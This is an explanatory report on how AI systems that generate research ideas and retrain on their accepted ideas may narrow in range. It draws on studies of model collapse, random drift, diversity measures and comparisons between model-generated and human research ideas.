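# Loss of research diversity when AI models train on their own accepted ideas

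## How a model comes to learn from its own accepted ideas

Language models can now propose research ideas, write code to test them and run the experiments. Many systems then give the successful ideas back to the model to shape its next proposals. Repeating this cycle may narrow the model's proposals to variants of a few approaches. In a related effect called model collapse, models trained over generations on model output degrade, losing rare cases first. In research systems, however, the output has passed a test before it returns to the model, and it is unclear whether testing protects the range of ideas or speeds up its loss.

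In this report, the proposer is the model that generates research ideas, and the filter is whatever decides which ideas are accepted. The filter can be an experiment, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or human reviewers. A research loop consists of repeated rounds of proposing, filtering and feeding accepted ideas back to the proposer. A direction is a kind of idea, such as "change the optimizer", that has many variants.

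### A loop that improves a training recipe

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a loop to improve the recipe for training a language model with 124 million parameters. The recipe is the training code and settings, including the model's architecture and learning rate. The researchers supplied a working baseline adapted from nanoGPT, a public codebase, and placed no limit on what the proposer could suggest.

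The proposer reads the baseline code and writes ideas in ordinary language, such as swapping one normalization layer for another or averaging the model's weights over successive checkpoints. For each idea, a coding model drafts ten patches in parallel, revises those that don't fit the codebase, and passes on the first that does. A scheduler then starts a 25-minute training run on free processors. After the run, the system measures the validation loss, the trained model's error in predicting text held back from training, and scores the idea by the reciprocal of that loss. The best ideas influence the next batch.

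During early development of the filter, several code changes let the model see future words in training, which made prediction trivially easy. The researchers then froze the evaluation settings and forced the model to predict one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. With these fixes, the score fairly measures how well a recipe does in 25 minutes on this particular model and data.

### Three routes back to the proposer

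Accepted ideas can influence later ones by changing the model that proposes them. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. If those examples are accepted ideas, the model becomes more likely to write ideas like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and each receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the open model Qwen3-30B, sampling 128 recipe ideas per round and running each on eight processors. An idea whose code crashed earned zero, so the reward favoured ideas that were easy to implement as well as ideas that worked. Both methods count here as retraining, which does not require running experiments.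 *EvoIdeator* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning for an idea generator in which a judge model scores each idea against a checklist.

Other loops feed accepted ideas back through the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In a separate version of their experiment, Si and colleagues split each new batch in two. For one part, the prompt contained earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants combining their strengths. For the other, it contained a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The split started even, then shifted towards variants of winners. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for designing algorithms (2025), keeps a database of programs for the same purpose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes a cycle in which the model receives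 some of the better-scoring programs and writes new versions, the best of which become the basis for later ones. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a very simple loop of this type. Its archive is little more than the current code, which includes every edit that improved the score.

These two routes differ in what remains when the loop stops. A proposer with fixed weights returns to its original mix of ideas once the archive is emptied, but a retrained proposer keeps the change. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by running an AlphaEvolve-style archive with and without reinforcement learning on two small open models. Models retrained in the loop later made faster progress without further training, both on the same problem and on problems outside their training. The change that persisted there was a gain in skill, but a loss of range could persist in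 the same way.

The slowest route is through the scientific literature. Somebody publishes an idea that came from a model, and the paper enters the training data for a later model. Research text is a significant part of such data. In the main training mix of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with documented sources, academic PDFs supply 13.6 percent of 5.93 trillion tokens, and papers from the preprint server arXiv supply another 0.86 percent. But the delay is long enough that almost all of this research predates today's research agents, since the PDF collection ends in December 2024 and the arXiv collection in April 2023.

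Later models will train on a different literature. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17 percent above trend from December 2025, and that mathematics submissions doubled within a year. The rise followed the release of models capable of long autonomous work, but the analysis used only counts and metadata, so it cannot show which papers contain a model's ideas. A paper's wording does not reliably show this either. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found traces of a model in the wording of 87 percent of astrophysics papers from the first half of 2026, but that includes papers in which a model only corrected the grammar of one section. Conversely, *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person can write an article in their own words around a model's answer, and no detector of AI text would flag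 it. It is therefore unknown how much of a model's own thinking returns to it through published work.

### What a verifier leaves open

Some filters are much more trustworthy than others. A verifier is a filter that reliably checks a definite property. For example, a proof checker checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. A good verifier keeps false results from getting back into the loop, but it may still let in unimportant ones. A proof checker accepts a trivial theorem as readily as a deep one because it checks only whether the proof is valid.

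In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis gives a personal example, a result labelled Theorem 0.5. Bessis knew it was true on first conceiving it and expected the proof to be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding concepts that made it easy to express, both of which had to happen before a proof checker could be used.

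Research loops add a further problem because the filter scores only what the proposer submits. A direction that nobody proposes gets no score, so its absence doesn't show in the results. Even a loop with a perfect verifier could show steady gains on a shrinking set of questions, and most current designs have no second signal that would reveal this. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 21 automated research systems and judged that 17 of them keep, rank or drop ideas by a single number. The classification is their own, in a paper that argues for a position, but whether a single number governs a loop is fairly easy to tell from its design.

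Some evidence also suggests that choosing questions is a separate weakness of models. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. If the human papers' agreement with one another counts as 100 percent, the proposals' agreement with those papers was about 26 percent for the literature cited and 18 percent for the ideas stated. Published papers are an imperfect measure of which research was worth doing, but the gap is wide enough that it is hard to assume the proposer will choose good questions and that only its answers need checking.

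### Measuring the range of ideas

Any measure of diversity needs a way to decide when two ideas are alike. The usual tool is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

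The simplest measure of diversity is the share of ideas that aren't duplicates. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) counts an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic exceeds 0.8. By that rule, only about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas on a topic were distinct, or 5 percent. The percentage depends on how many ideas are generated, because each new idea has more earlier ones it could duplicate, so two systems can be compared only at equal numbers of ideas.

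Average distance requires no arbitrary threshold. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured the mean cosine distance between all pairs of ideas within a research area and found 0.554 for AI-generated ideas and 0.599 for human papers. However, two tight clusters far apart may have the same average distance as evenly scattered ideas. A clustering algorithm can reveal the difference by grouping neighbouring embeddings and counting the groups, each of which roughly represents one research direction. The count ignores group size, so a direction with a thousand ideas counts the same as one with five.

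Shannon entropy takes the sizes into account. If direction *i* has share *p*ᵢ of the ideas, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose a proposer's ideas are split evenly among four directions. Each direction contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the shares are instead 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the dominant direction contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.043 bits, and each rare one contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066 bits, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one, whereas a plain count gives 4 in both.

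Counts and entropies can even move in opposite directions. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained the small language model GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24 percent fewer distinct words than the original, yet its collision entropy, which gives more weight to common items than Shannon entropy does, had risen by 0.91 bits. Rare words had disappeared, and the remaining words were used more evenly. The experiment measured vocabulary, not research ideas, but the same arithmetic applies to both, so anyone who reports only an entropy could miss the loss of rare research directions.

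A more basic choice is whether to measure surface diversity, which is how much proposals differ in wording or lines of code, or semantic diversity, which is how much they differ in what they try to do. For example, one edit to a training recipe might double the learning rate in a settings file, another might rewrite the function that lowers the rate over time, and a third might give each layer its own rate. These edits touch different files and share hardly any text, but all three adjust the learning rate.

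In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this split in loops that edit training code and keep whatever improves a score. They measured surface diversity as the average edit distance between code changes, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one change into another, scaled for length. They measured semantic diversity by clustering one-sentence descriptions of each edit's purpose and by sorting the edits into nine kinds. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, surface diversity hardly changed, while the number of semantic clusters fell by 50 to 70 percent. On one task, tuning a model to follow instructions, the entropy over kinds of edit dropped from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between rounds 30 and 300, which is equivalent to going from nearly six equally common kinds of edit to a little over three.

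### The argument in five premises

The worry about research loops breaks down into five claims:

1. Proposals start out concentrated.
2. Finite samples drop rare directions by chance.
3. Selection magnifies small differences in acceptance, even when the filter is reliable.
4. Some lost directions were worth more than those kept.
5. Nothing outside the loop restores them.

If all five claims hold, a research loop will narrow, the narrowing will do real harm, and the loop will not recover by itself. The first three claims concern only whether the range of ideas shrinks. Someone could accept those three and still welcome the result, arguing that a field should abandon ideas that don't work.

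In the recipe experiment, the model's ideas were concentrated before any learning took place. Of the 128 ideas in the first batch from Qwen3-30B, 51 proposed either swapping normalization layers or averaging checkpoints. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that ideas from several other models also cluster, mostly around bridging existing lines of work and synthesizing known methods, while human papers spread more widely. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that semantic entropy drops substantially after that training, though in stories rather than research proposals.

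A direction can be lost by chance because each batch is finite. A direction with a 1 percent share appears about once in 128 ideas on average, so some batches will contain none, and a loop that trains only on its own samples then has no examples from that direction. Selection adds a consistent bias to this random loss. If ideas in one direction pass the filter 60 percent of the time and ideas in another 50 percent, the first direction's share grows every round, even when every filtering decision is correct. After 68 rounds of reinforcement learning in the recipe experiment, the two most common ideas made up 119 of 128 proposals.

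Establishing whether the lost directions were valuable is much harder. The best recipe from the archive version of the experiment reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. The human record on the same benchmark was about 2.1 minutes, so far better recipes existed, but they may not have been in directions the loop dropped, since it may never have come near them. Some evidence suggests that unusual ideas tend to be worse. When experts reviewed the *IdeaTaste* proposals without knowing their origin, they rated the ones that matched no human paper lowest. Ideas are often unusual because they are weak, but the premise requires only that a few unusual ideas are not.

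The claim that nothing restores lost directions depends most on how people build and use the loop. Srivastava cites a proof by Marchi and colleagues that, at most settings of sampling randomness, closed-loop retraining ends in either a few outputs or uniform noise unless enough fresh data enter each round. Asking the proposer for something completely different, as Si and colleagues did, is a weaker remedy than adding fresh data because the new ideas still come from the same model. Human researchers are the obvious outside source of ideas. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to an increase in the number of distinct authors. More authors should bring in more independent ideas, unless they are all consulting the same few models.

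## How much model-generated research ideas repeat one another

The first premise is that a proposer's ideas are concentrated before it has learned from any of them. Researchers can test this by sampling many ideas from a model with fixed weights and measuring how much they overlap. In most such tests, models repeat themselves and one another more than human researchers do. The results differ on the size of the gap and how much of it a better prompt can close.

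### Sampling one model thousands of times

The oldest of these measurements is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. The researchers chose seven topics in prompting research and asked for 4,000 short ideas on each. Every request included example ideas and ten related papers, which the researchers drew at random to vary the starting material. It also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The share of new ideas still fell as sampling continued, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at the roughly 200 mentioned earlier.

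A model drawing evenly from 10,000 possible ideas would have produced about 3,300 distinct ones in 4,000 attempts, rather than 200. The figure of 200 depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. It also can't be compared with human output, because nobody knows how many distinct ideas a group of human researchers would produce in 4,000 attempts on one narrow topic.

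In the same study, expert reviewers read single ideas without knowing their source and rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. This kind of review can easily miss repetition, because a reviewer who sees one idea at a time cannot tell how often the model has proposed similar ones.

The plateau may also come later for other models and tasks. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for new products that college students could buy for under 50 dollars. As the pool grew from 100 AI ideas to 1,000, it covered more of the range of possible ideas and came close to the coverage of human ideas, although some parts of the range that people had explored remained hard to reach. This is compatible with the result for 4,000 research ideas, since the pool was smaller and the task was different. Together, the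 two results suggest that the height of the plateau depends on the model, the prompt and the topic.

### Comparisons with human papers

Tang and Yang compared model-generated ideas with human work across 12 scientific fields. They defined 155 research areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work, then gave AI agents sets of five related papers from an area and asked for a new idea. They combined five models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that organize a model's work. In the simplest framework, the model reads the papers and answers once. In the other four, it can search the literature and then criticizes its own drafts, plans in stages, simulates a dialogue between a postdoc and a doctoral student, or runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All five frameworks include an explicit instruction to be novel. The experiment produced 219,655 usable ideas.

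To limit the effect of writing style, Tang and Yang had a model extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, then compared the embeddings of those extracts. The mean distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers. No framework reached the human figure, though the one that plans in stages came closest, at 0.570. The simulated dialogue had the lowest mean distance, 0.541, although its prompt asked for something "unlike anything seen before".

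The gap appeared in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, where AI ideas were slightly more spread out than human papers, but the difference was only 0.008 and not statistically significant.

Tang and Yang also measured how far ideas moved from the five starting papers. AI ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the centre of those papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them. The AI ideas were closer in every field, including mathematics. Some of the difference probably arises because the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Their prompts presented all five papers as the background for one idea, whereas a human paper counted as follow-on work even if it cited only one of the five in passing.

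The frameworks differed more on this measure. A model that answered at once stayed within 0.265 of its starting papers, while the simulated dialogue reached 0.382. The dialogue produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers, but those ideas were also the most similar to one another.

When the agents departed from the starting papers, they usually kept the research question and changed the method. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas had a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4 percent included a new method.

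### Mixing different models

Ideas from different models mostly fall in the same parts of each research area, so pooling models adds only some diversity. Tang and Yang measured the distances between ideas from different sources. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, and ideas from different frameworks 0.572. The overall average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human ideas, so mixing sources closes a little over a third of the gap. A research loop with five proposers would start with a somewhat wider range of ideas than a loop with one, but nowhere near five times as wide.

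*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found a similar overlap between two models from different companies. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas that were closer to each other than to the ideas human authors had developed from those papers. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.72 between Qwen's and the human ideas, and 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human ideas.

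### Which kinds of idea are overused or missing

Embedding distance is a crude measure because it combines subject, mechanism and method into one number, and a gap of 0.045 has no obvious practical meaning. Sorting ideas into named categories gives results that are easier to interpret.

*Measuring the Gap* compared human and AI research ideas using 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the researchers used a model to identify four to eight earlier works that could have led to its main idea. Nine language models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed new ideas. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven types of motivation (such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a disconnected literature) and seven types of contribution (such as a formal derivation, a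 new tool or a synthesis). On a trial set of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

The study reports normalized entropy, which is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, so a value of 1 means all seven types are equally common. Raising 7 to the power of the normalized entropy gives the effective number of types.

| Source of ideas | Motivation: normalized entropy | Effective types | Contribution: normalized entropy | Effective types |
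|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | 6.1 | 0.920 | 6.0 |
| Most varied model | 0.758 | 4.4 | 0.879 | 5.5 |
| Least varied model | 0.550 | 2.9 | 0.723 | 4.1 |

Much of the difference comes from how often the models propose connecting separate literatures or methods. Depending on the model, between 47 and 64 percent of AI ideas started from the claim that these ought to be connected, compared with 12 percent of human ideas. When the researchers reduced each idea to a one-sentence summary, "integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of summaries for two of the models and 2 percent for human papers. Human authors were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something, such as a faulty component of an existing method.

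The task may encourage this preference. The researchers told the models to look for gaps across several papers, which is close to asking for a connection, while the human authors had no such instruction. The preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full papers. But the models always had to turn a handful of related papers into one idea, so the entropy figures may overstate how narrow the models would be with a freer choice.

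Sorting ideas into seven broad categories would hide the absence of rare kinds, such as null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect does not exist. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. Human authors had proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8 percent of the papers, and every model proposed them far less often. For 90.6 percent of the papers that did contain one, none of the models proposed a null hypothesis.

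Null hypotheses are therefore rare in human research and even rarer in model proposals. The comparison isn't perfect, because some authors will have had preliminary results suggesting that an effect was absent. But the gap remained when the models received longer extracts from the papers, and agents that could search the web also rarely proposed null hypotheses. This matters because null hypotheses mark the limits of a theory, and models that rarely propose them will not often lead anyone to test those limits.

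### Newer models and longer reasoning

Many of the tested models were small or old. Four of Tang and Yang's five had between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of 232,800 attempts because of its cost. In that small sample, its ideas varied the least of the five, with an average distance of 0.518 between them, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. But its ideas may have been better individually, because they resembled papers that had been cited about as often as human follow-on work, which was not true of the other four models' ideas.

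Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, produce more diverse ideas. Bao and colleagues compared seven of them with 19 models that answer directly. Hypotheses from the direct models clustered tightly, while those from the reasoning models were about as diverse as the human authors' own. *Measuring the Gap* switched reasoning on and off within the same model and found that reasoning narrowed the ideas. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a missing connection rose from 50 to 71 percent, and the effective number of motivation types fell from 3.6 to 2.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction, but less.

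The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured the spread of answers to a given puzzle. Ten hypotheses that each linked a disease to a different gene would look diverse on that measure, but all ten might count as one type in a system of seven categories. Bao and colleagues also gave the models their puzzles, so human authors had already chosen the questions. Reasoning models also differ from direct ones in age and training, and any of these differences could have contributed to their wider range. The on-off comparison is better controlled, but it covers only two models. It is too early to conclude that reasoning eliminates repetition or that it generally increases it.

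Zhong and colleagues tested more recent models, including one released in September 2026. The models wrote proposals in sets of 300. The researchers split each proposal into parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and counted how many parts it shared with the most similar proposals. Their diversity score is the proportion of parts that none of those similar proposals shared, with more weight on parts that rarely match.

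When the agents knew only their field, they scored far below the human papers on range. In machine learning systems, the human papers scored 85 percent, and the newest model, K2 Horizon, scored 49. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 17 percent, while Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 35.

Recent agents can also explore too little within a single project before committing to an approach, as they often did in the pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In response, the researchers required an agent to explore for 48 hours before it could start writing its paper, unless a second agent judged that it had already explored enough.

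### What a prompt can change

Asking a model to be original has little effect. Tang and Yang's frameworks all included this request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept repeating itself even when the prompt listed its earlier titles. Giving the model a different starting point each time works much better.

Zhong and colleagues assigned each agent a research topic, with common topics in the literature assigned more often. This raised K2 Horizon's diversity score in machine learning systems from 49 to 83 percent. The score reached almost 85 percent, just short of the human score, when agents could also read proposals from an earlier round. The comparison with humans slightly favors the model, because the human set was larger, at 5,188 papers, and each paper in a larger set has more chances of a close match. The large improvement from assigning topics doesn't depend on the human score.

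In the field of automated research, a set of human papers covered 200 different tasks. An equal-sized set of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 when the model chose freely, and 192 when its agents were assigned topics and could read earlier proposals. Terwiesch and colleagues similarly found that random personas, design constraints and step-by-step prompts brought the diversity of product ideas almost up to the human level.

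These results show that models can produce a wide range of ideas, which rules out the strong version of the first premise. They are still consistent with a weaker version, that models produce less variety when they choose their own topics, because the added variety came from outside the model. Zhong and colleagues took their topics from an existing literature and decided how often to assign each one. In another condition, they showed agents a map of how crowded each direction in the field was and let them choose. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout's diversity score then fell slightly, from 35 to 33 percent, and Gemini's from 17 to 15. Telling the agents which directions were neglected was not enough to make them choose those directions. A research loop that picks its own topics is much closer to this condition than to the one with assigned topics.

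More diverse proposals did not necessarily match later human research more closely. Assigning topics changed the match with later human papers far less than it changed diversity. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the match levelled off well below the human level.

### Groups of agents

Many research systems use several agents that discuss ideas in different roles, partly to produce a wider range of ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated research groups in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. For each way of organizing a group, they ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics, and each discussion produced one proposal. They measured diversity mainly with the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between every pair of ideas to calculate an effective number of distinct ideas, without predefined categories. When experts judged which of two sets was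 more varied, the score matched their judgment 87 percent of the time.

The group's organization made a large difference. Groups of early-career researchers without a leader scored 8.1, while groups of experts from different disciplines scored 4.6. In groups with a leader, agents opened turns with phrases of agreement such as "Building on" in about 61 percent of sessions and used phrases of open disagreement in fewer than 1 percent.

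Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to authority, but their scores only partly support this. Groups with a leader scored 6.9, the second-highest result, while groups with no assigned roles scored 5.6. In another test, without a hierarchy, senior personas produced more diverse ideas than junior ones. The wording of roles affects diversity, but no simple rule about seniority fits all the results.

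The findings on independence are more consistent. Discussions began with the widest range of ideas when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's. Groups of three agents produced 1.03 effective ideas per agent and groups of seven produced 0.47, so more than doubling the group size raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

But contact between agents doesn't always narrow their ideas. When Zhong and colleagues let agents with assigned topics read one another's earlier proposals, the diversity of K2 Horizon's proposals rose slightly in three fields and fell in one. Those agents each wrote a separate proposal, whereas those in Chen and colleagues' groups had to contribute to a shared one. Pressure to agree may therefore reduce diversity more than exposure to other agents' ideas does.

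### Human papers and human judgement as standards

Most of these comparisons use the ideas in finished human papers, which have already been filtered. Researchers drop ideas that fail early, reviewers reject others, and journals prefer positive results. The models' proposals had not gone through this process. If filtering removes variety, human researchers' first ideas are more diverse than their papers, and the true gap in diversity between humans and models is larger than the measured one. But papers also reflect months of experiments and chance discoveries, which may make them differ from one another more than first ideas do. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

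A fairer test would compare model proposals with human researchers' first ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* collected 49 such ideas across seven topics to compare quality, but that is too few to measure range. The human baseline may also be narrowing. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes a study that links scientists' use of AI to a fall of nearly 5 percent in the range of topics they investigate.

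People who choose among a model's ideas may not favour the unusual ones. Bao and colleagues asked the preprints' authors to rate AI hypotheses about their own puzzles, and received usable ratings from 5,259 scientists. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. How likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true also affected their willingness about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty. Knowing that the hypotheses came from AI may have made them more cautious, but this probably wasn't the only cause, because a preference for safe and familiar projects is also common in human research.

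The three model judges that Bao and colleagues tested gave most hypotheses scores in the upper middle of the scale, and their ratings did not correlate above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. Two of them also rated the authors' own hypotheses, and both judged the AI hypotheses more novel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 4.36. Such a judge could easily accept a common AI idea as original.

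These judges were 2025 models, and training can improve on them. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, and it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69 percent of the time. But even a judge that rates each hypothesis accurately would have to compare it with the others in the batch to detect repetition.

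## How rare directions disappear by chance

A proposer that favours a few directions still occasionally proposes others. The second premise is that a research loop can lose these rare directions by chance, even if they are as good as the common ones and the filter is not biased against them. The mathematics behind this is old and simple, and it explains part of model collapse. How much the loss matters depends on how many ideas the loop accepts in each round and whether it keeps those from earlier rounds.

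### A language model trained on its own text

The best-known demonstration of model collapse used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial text, used that model to write another dataset, and so on.

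After each generation, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. The models trained on generated text did worse than the one fine-tuned on real articles, although they still learned part of the task. When every generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

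The researchers also used the first model to score text from later generations. The first model gave a high probability to more and more of this text, but a few sequences appeared that it would almost never have generated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare phrases disappear first because a finite dataset can miss them, just as a batch of ideas can miss a rare direction. A model trained on that dataset is then less likely to write them, whereas a common phrase becomes only slightly more or less frequent each time. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output no longer resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

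But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance. They generated the text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This favours common text in every generation, so it probably caused some of the narrowing. The claim that chance alone is enough rests on the mathematics.

### The arithmetic of random drift

The Wright-Fisher model, which biologists had by the early 1930s, describes how gene variants disappear by chance. It assumes a population of constant size in which each member of a new generation copies its gene from a randomly chosen member of the previous one. Some variants leave more copies than others by chance, and a variant that leaves none disappears. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that repeatedly fitting a simple word-frequency model to its own output follows exactly this process, with words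 in place of gene variants. In a research loop, the variants are research directions and the population is the set of accepted ideas.

Suppose that a loop accepts *M* ideas per round, that every direction has the same chance of acceptance, and that the retrained proposer exactly reproduces the mix of directions among the accepted ideas. If a direction has share *p*, each accepted idea has a probability of 1 − *p* of belonging to some other direction. The chance that the direction is missing from all *M* ideas is therefore

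P(absent) = (1 − *p*)ᴹ

The direction's expected share in the next round is still *p*, because gains and losses balance out. But a direction that falls to zero cannot return, since the proposer copies only what it was trained on. After enough rounds, only one direction remains. Each direction's chance of being the last one equals its starting share, so a direction that starts at 1 percent takes over in one run out of a hundred on average.

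A convenient measure of diversity here is the probability that two ideas drawn at random belong to different directions:

D = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

To see how D changes, draw two ideas from the new mix. With probability 1/*M*, both are copies of the same accepted idea, so they must match. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the old mix, which differ with probability D. This gives

expected D after one round = (1 − 1/*M*) × D

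When Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated this process, the results were within 0.5 percent of the formula.

### A loop that accepts 100 ideas per round

With *M* = 100, a direction with a 1 percent share disappears in the first round with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53 percent after two rounds and more than 80 percent after ten. Diversity falls more slowly, by 1 percent per round on average, and takes about 69 rounds to halve.

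Because of this difference in speed, D, like entropy, can stay high even as rare directions disappear. If one direction has half of the ideas and 50 others have 1 percent each, D is 0.745. In one round, about 18 of the 50 rare directions disappear on average, while D falls only to about 0.738.

This loss happens even when the filter favours no direction, but a neutral filter can speed it up by accepting very few ideas. If the filter picks one idea in ten at random from a batch of 128, only about 13 get through. A direction with a 1 percent share is then missing from the accepted ideas 88 percent of the time, and diversity halves in about nine rounds. The speed of drift depends on the number of accepted ideas, which may be far smaller than the number of proposals.

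The average time until the first of many rare states disappears is proportional to the number of samples per round, according to a formula that Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. They simulated a distribution with 100 states and a million samples per round, and the first state disappeared after 45.6 rounds on average, close to the formula's prediction of 46.4. The formula is an approximation that can fail with fewer than about 200 samples, so the exact expression above is safer for a small research loop.

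The loss of the first rare direction is more informative than the point when only one direction remains, because a loop may lose most of its range long before then. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) covers the stages in between, with upper and lower bounds on the number of distinct items that survive a given number of rounds.

The theory also suggests that comparing several runs of the same loop could distinguish chance from selection. Under pure drift, different directions should come to dominate different runs, whereas selection should push the runs towards the same ones. Drift across separate runs is therefore less damaging than a single run would suggest, because one run may keep a direction that another has lost. Merging models can sometimes recover lost abilities.

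### How trained networks differ from exact copying

The Wright-Fisher model assumes that a retrained network reproduces the mix in its training data exactly, which real networks don't do. Gilestro retrained several kinds of network on their own output and compared the results with a known true distribution. Networks that generated sequences smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen. They therefore lost diversity more slowly than expected from drift, but also kept some variants that had no basis in the data.

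An image generator concentrated on the most common kinds of image. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations without real data it drew only one kind.

Benati and colleagues retrained a small network on sequences with 30 possible states and found almost no departure from drift. With 100,000 samples per round, the first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times across 100 runs closely matched their formula. The size of the departure evidently depends on the network and the task.

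A language model that proposes research ideas is probably like the smoothing networks, because it gives every possible text a nonzero probability and learned about optimizers before the loop began. One batch without an optimizer idea won't erase that knowledge from its weights, so optimizer ideas can return after their share falls to zero, which the simple model doesn't allow. The practical difference may still be small. If a direction's share falls to one in 10,000, a loop that generates 100 ideas per round will propose it about once every 100 rounds.

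Smoothing also makes a loss harder to notice. Gilestro points out that a smoothing network can keep every item but badly distort their proportions, so counting the surviving items understates the damage. Someone monitoring a research loop would need to track how often each direction appears, in samples large enough to include the rare ones.

Even a direction's share can be misleading if the ideas inside it have changed. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real clothing images and the previous model's output, some of it with random changes added. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The random changes had pushed other images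 into the bag category while making many real bags less typical. In a research loop, the number of ideas labelled "change the optimizer" could likewise hold steady while the distinctive ones disappeared.

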